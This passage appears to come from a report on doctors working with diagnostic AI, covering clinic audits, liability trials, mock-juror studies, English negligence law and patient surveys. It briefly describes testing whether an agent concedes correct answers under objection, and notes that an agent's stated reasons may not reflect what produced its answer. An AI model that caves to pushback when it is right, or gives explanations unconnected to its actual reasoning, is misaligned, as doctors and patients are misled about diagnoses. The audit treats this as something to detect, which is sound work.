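A clinic can find out how its own doctors and its own agent behave with a small, repeated audit.

1. *Log first answers.* The clinic uses locked assessments for a random sample of patients, and stores the final answer and the eventual diagnosis with them. The sample has to include cases in which the two agreed. Over time, the first answers will also show whether the doctors' unaided accuracy is falling.
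2. *Seed errors.* Doctors work through past cases with known outcomes, some of which come with a wrong answer from the AI. The agent's own past mistakes are better material than invented ones, which may be too easy to spot. Most of the advice should be correct, because doctors who find an error in every second case will become unusually suspicious. Some of the correct answers should look surprising, to catch doctors who reject anything unexpected. Seeded errors should never reach the care of a current patient.
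3. *Calculate switch rates by who was right.* The clinic reports them separately for junior and senior staff, along with the errors corrected and the right answers lost. Small numbers mislead here. If doctors adopt three of ten wrong answers, the true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 65%, whereas 15 of 50 narrows it to between 18% and 45%.
4. *Challenge the agent.* Using the same past cases, someone objects to its right and wrong answers in the same words and counts how often it gives way to each.

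If doctors often switch to the AI's answer whether or not it is right, the clinic could hide that answer until they have committed to their own, or send disagreements to a second person who hasn't seen it. If doctors rarely switch even when the AI is right, they need to see how often they have overruled correct answers, and more warnings would make matters worse. If the agent gives way as readily when it is right as when it is wrong, doctors should ignore its concessions and rerun the case in a fresh session, including any new finding but not their own diagnosis. The clinic should repeat the fourth step whenever the developer updates the model, since the two settings of GPT-5 show how much a change in configuration alone can alter the result.

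## How responsibility and liability affect the decision

Unlike an AI agent, the doctor who works with it can lose a lawsuit or a medical licence. The doctor therefore has reasons to agree or disagree with the agent that are unrelated to the patient's illness.

Suppose an AI flags possible bleeding on a brain scan. The doctor sees none and, having taken the flag into account, puts the probability of a bleed at 3%. If missing a bleed is 19 times as bad for the patient as an unnecessary second scan, a second scan is worthwhile only if the probability of a bleed is above 5%, so the doctor should overrule the AI. But the doctor also risks a lawsuit over a missed bleed and bears almost none of the cost of the scan. If that risk makes a miss 99 times as bad from the doctor's point of view, the threshold falls to 1%, and the doctor orders the scan despite still thinking the AI is probably wrong.

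In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, an interview study, three of 20 clinicians were concerned about the legal consequences of not following an AI's recommendation. Doctors also disagree about who should be responsible for the AI's mistakes. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

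### A trial of three responsibility rules

Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested whether such rules change diagnoses. They randomly assigned 105 licensed physicians in China to four groups and analysed the 96 who passed attention checks, 24 in each group. For each of ten vignettes based on questions from the national licensing exam, the physicians gave a diagnosis and a confidence rating, then saw GPT-5.2's advice and reasons. They could revise their answer if it differed from the advice.

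The groups differed only in what they read about responsibility. According to the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *How different ways of assigning responsibility affect doctors when using artificial intelligence* (2026), physicians in the full-responsibility group read that they alone were responsible for the final diagnosis and its consequences. The equal-responsibility group read that they shared this responsibility equally with the AI. The dynamic-responsibility group saw a reminder to check before deciding whenever their diagnosis differed from the AI's. The control group read nothing specific about responsibility.

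| Rule | Correct final diagnoses | Difference from control (95% confidence interval) | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 59.2% | – | 0.15 |
| Full | 59.6% | +0.4 points (−8.9 to 9.8) | 0.19 |
| Equal | 49.6% | −9.6 points (−19.9 to 0.7) | 0.38 |
| Dynamic | 71.7% | +12.5 points (4.3 to 20.7) | 0.04 |

Telling physicians that they alone were responsible made no clear difference. The lower accuracy under equal responsibility could be due to chance, but the worse calibration was statistically significant. Liu and Wu suggest that people who share responsibility may leave part of the thinking to the AI, though they did not measure this.

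The paper defines the gap in the last column case by case, but a gap of 0.04 is hardly possible on that definition when 28% of the answers were wrong. The figure presumably compares average confidence with the overall share of correct answers. If so, it shows that physicians under the dynamic rule were about as confident on average as they should have been, but it doesn't show whether they knew which of their answers were wrong.

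Physicians under the equal or dynamic rule revised their answers more often than the other two groups did, and their revision rates did not differ significantly. The dynamic group presumably made better revisions. The equal group revised more than the control group without becoming more accurate, which is puzzling because a model as recent as GPT-5.2 should do well on exam questions. Liu and Wu do not report the model's own score, so it is unclear whether any group outperformed it.

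The session took about ten minutes and involved no patients, and mistakes had no consequences for the physicians outside the simulation. The dynamic rule also combined a reminder of responsibility with a prompt to check, and the prompt might have worked as well on its own. Both appeared only after a disagreement, so they could not expose a mistake that the physician and the AI shared. Liu and Wu preregistered their plan before collecting data, although they entered the trial in a clinical registry only afterwards. The result justifies testing such a prompt in a clinic, where doctors may learn to click past it.

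### What mock jurors hold against a doctor

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, Axios, November 2026) reports that doctors who overrule an AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. The main experiment behind the news appeared in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 members of the public two invented lawsuits, one against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and one against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality in the chest (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). The researchers randomly varied what participants read about the AI and asked them to decide whether the radiologist was liable.

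| What participants read about the brain bleed | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its all-clear results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 73% |

In the chest case, 79% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer that the radiologist missed. Participants who learned the AI's error rate were less likely to rule against a radiologist who had disagreed with the AI.

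Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, a follow-up published in March 2026, tested whether the radiologist's way of working affects how jurors judge liability. It had 282 mock jurors read about the same missed bleed. When the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after the AI flagged it, nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. The figure was 53% when the radiologist had read the scan before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. That is close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment, so an independent first reading may remove most of the penalty. But the radiologist who read the scan independently also looked at it twice, so jurors may have been rewarding the extra effort.

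These participants read short summaries, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. Most malpractice claims also settle before trial. In every version where the AI and the radiologist disagreed, the AI was right and the patient had been harmed. The experiments therefore show how people judge a doctor who wrongly overruled an AI, but not how they judge one who made a mistake by following one.

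In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) had participants read about a cancer patient harmed after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice to give a standard or non-standard dose of chemotherapy. The analysis covered 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The researchers included the physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries.

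All three groups considered it less reasonable to reject AI advice to give the standard dose than to accept it. The difference was about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale for US adults and German physicians, and 0.5 for German adults. Part of this difference may reflect disapproval of departing from standard care, because a doctor who rejected the advice also rejected the standard dose. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, however, participants rated acceptance and rejection about equally. If only standard care had mattered, they should have rated rejection higher. The AI's recommendation apparently offset the departure from standard care, even among physicians, although the physician sample was too small to rule out a modest preference.

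### How legal risk turns a check into deference

A radiologist who knows these results has a personal reason to accept every abnormality the AI flags, because overruling a correct alarm may lead to a lawsuit, while following a false one usually leads to another test. Bernstein fears more defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves, which costs money and makes patients anxious.

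In the 100-case example, a doctor who always defers to the AI to avoid lawsuits scores 87, while a pair with the switching rates seen in experiments scores 80. Fear of liability could make a clinic's results look better, but the clinic would be paying for a check that never changes an answer. Automation bias also makes doctors defer, but a doctor who defers for fear of a lawsuit has noticed the AI's mistake and accepts it anyway, so training doctors to notice mistakes won't help.

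A doctor can also avoid a visible disagreement by reading the AI's answer before committing to their own. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some hospitals permanently store the AI's findings with the images. If the AI was right, lawyers can easily show that in a later lawsuit, but the doctor's reasons for overruling it survive only if somebody wrote them down. Locked first assessments preserve those reasons, but a doctor who expects lawyers to read them may list every dangerous disease, which makes the assessments less useful.

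The right to overrule an AI doesn't remove the pressure to agree with it. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* reports that California passed a law in 2026 requiring health facilities to let clinicians use their independent judgement when they work with clinical AI. Such a law can stop a hospital from punishing a doctor who disagrees with the AI, but a jury may still hold that disagreement against the doctor.

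The American Medical Association wants new laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients, and to make developers carry insurance and disclose performance data. Disclosure could help, since mock jurors were more lenient when they were told the AI's error rates. A shield could backfire if it protected doctors who followed a wrong AI but not those who overruled a correct one, because deferring to the AI would become even safer legally than overruling it.

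### A procedure for conflicts, and the objections to each option

Legal doctrine is more lenient towards a doctor who disagrees with an AI than the mock jurors were. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, analyses English law, under which doctors are not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what they did and that opinion is logically defensible. She argues that an AI's better average record does not by itself oblige a doctor to follow it, because the AI may not outperform that particular doctor with that particular patient.

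Berz argues that a doctor may have to justify departing from an AI's advice if three conditions hold: the device is lawful to use for this patient, a body such as NICE (which issues clinical guidance in England) has endorsed it, and the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it gave that advice. A doctor who blindly follows advice that contradicts the clinical signs may also be negligent. Berz excludes generative AI from her analysis. An agent's fluent reasons would not necessarily meet the third condition, because they may not be what produced its answer.

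Even an endorsed system will sometimes contradict the doctor, so Berz recommends a structured procedure and considers three options.

- **Algorithmic adjudication.** A standard model analyses the conflicting judgements and decides. This is fast and consistent, but Berz objects that it may neglect the patient's particular circumstances. It may also repeat the first AI's mistake if both learned from similar data.
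- **A second physician.** Another doctor brings experience and can take the context into account. Berz objects that this uses scarce staff and may add another subjective opinion. Under the rule of disagreement, every conflict would incur that cost.
- **Patient involvement.** The doctor tells the patient about both recommendations, and they decide together. This respects the patient's autonomy, but Berz objects that patients can't be expected to judge between two experts when they are not equipped to assess either.

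The last objection is convincing for questions of fact, such as whether a scan shows a bleed. It is much weaker when the disagreement is about which risks to take, because the patient bears them. Patients can also supply missing findings, such as whether they sleep comfortably lying flat.

Berz suggests combining algorithmic analysis with a second medical opinion and automatically referring high-stakes cases to a human, particularly when the AI reports low confidence or high risk. Checking for low confidence would not catch cases where the AI is confident but wrong, so a clinic should also refer cases in which the doctor can name a finding that the AI missed. She adds that hospitals may need standing panels of doctors, data scientists, lawyers and ethicists. These panels could set the rules and review past conflicts, but they would be too slow for a patient with a suspected brain bleed.

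A procedure chosen in advance also gives the doctor some protection. The doctor can show that they followed the clinic's rule and explain what happened at each step, instead of having to defend a lone decision to ignore the machine. None of the mock-jury experiments tested whether jurors would be more lenient towards a doctor who had followed such a rule.

### What patients say they will accept

Surveys suggest that many patients will accept AI decisions if a doctor can overrule them. In a West Health-Gallup survey of 5,330 US adults, 56% said they would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions that their doctor could change or override (HealthDay, 2026). Only 9% were comfortable without a doctor's review. In a separate survey of 1,007 clinicians, 36% thought most of their patients would be comfortable with AI decisions subject to an override.

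For medical images, 53% of patients accepted an AI's decision that a doctor could override, and 52% accepted a doctor's decision made with some help from AI. Only 13% accepted a decision made with no doctor involved. Patients apparently care more about whether a doctor can step in than about who makes the initial decision.

People were less favourable in a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of more than 3,400 US adults, covered in CBS News' *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims*: 60% were uncomfortable with doctors using AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment. Gallup reminded people in its question that the doctor could override the AI, which may explain part of the difference. Neither survey shows what patients would think if the doctor were afraid to override it.

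### What the record should hold

Berz argues that doctors should document both their final decision and how they came to accept, modify or reject an AI's output. Missing records can count against whoever should have kept them. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co*, the court viewed the claimant's evidence more favourably because the employer had failed to carry out compulsory noise measurements. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan*, by contrast, the court refused to treat a missing call log this way because nobody had a duty to keep one.

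The record of a joint decision needs four entries. The table shows them for the breathless woman, assuming her new ultrasound is normal.

| Entry | In the invented case |
|---|---|
| Both first assessments, with times and main findings | Doctor: heart failure 70%, because of the neck vein, crackles and swollen ankles. Agent: lung injury 65%, heart failure 20%, because of the nitrofurantoin and the earlier normal ultrasound |
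| The point of disagreement | After sharing findings, heart failure at 54% and 33%. They disagree about how much an ultrasound from four months ago still counts |
| The rule applied | A further test decides. Before the test, both agreed on what a normal or abnormal result would mean. The doctor replaced the nitrofurantoin in the meantime |
| The reason for the outcome | The new ultrasound was normal, which lowered heart failure to 15% and 7%. They will investigate her lungs next |

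The doctor should write down the reason for the decision when making it, because it is hard to reconstruct honestly once the patient's outcome is known. The reason should name the finding or argument that decided the case, and "the AI disagreed" is not enough. When the doctor and the AI agreed from the start, the record needs only each one's first assessment and the shared conclusion.

The software should add the AI's version and exact output to the record of a joint decision. Under the EU's AI Act, organisations that use high-risk systems will have to keep the automatic logs for at least six months. But malpractice cases can take years, so a clinic should keep the record for as long as it keeps the patient's notes.
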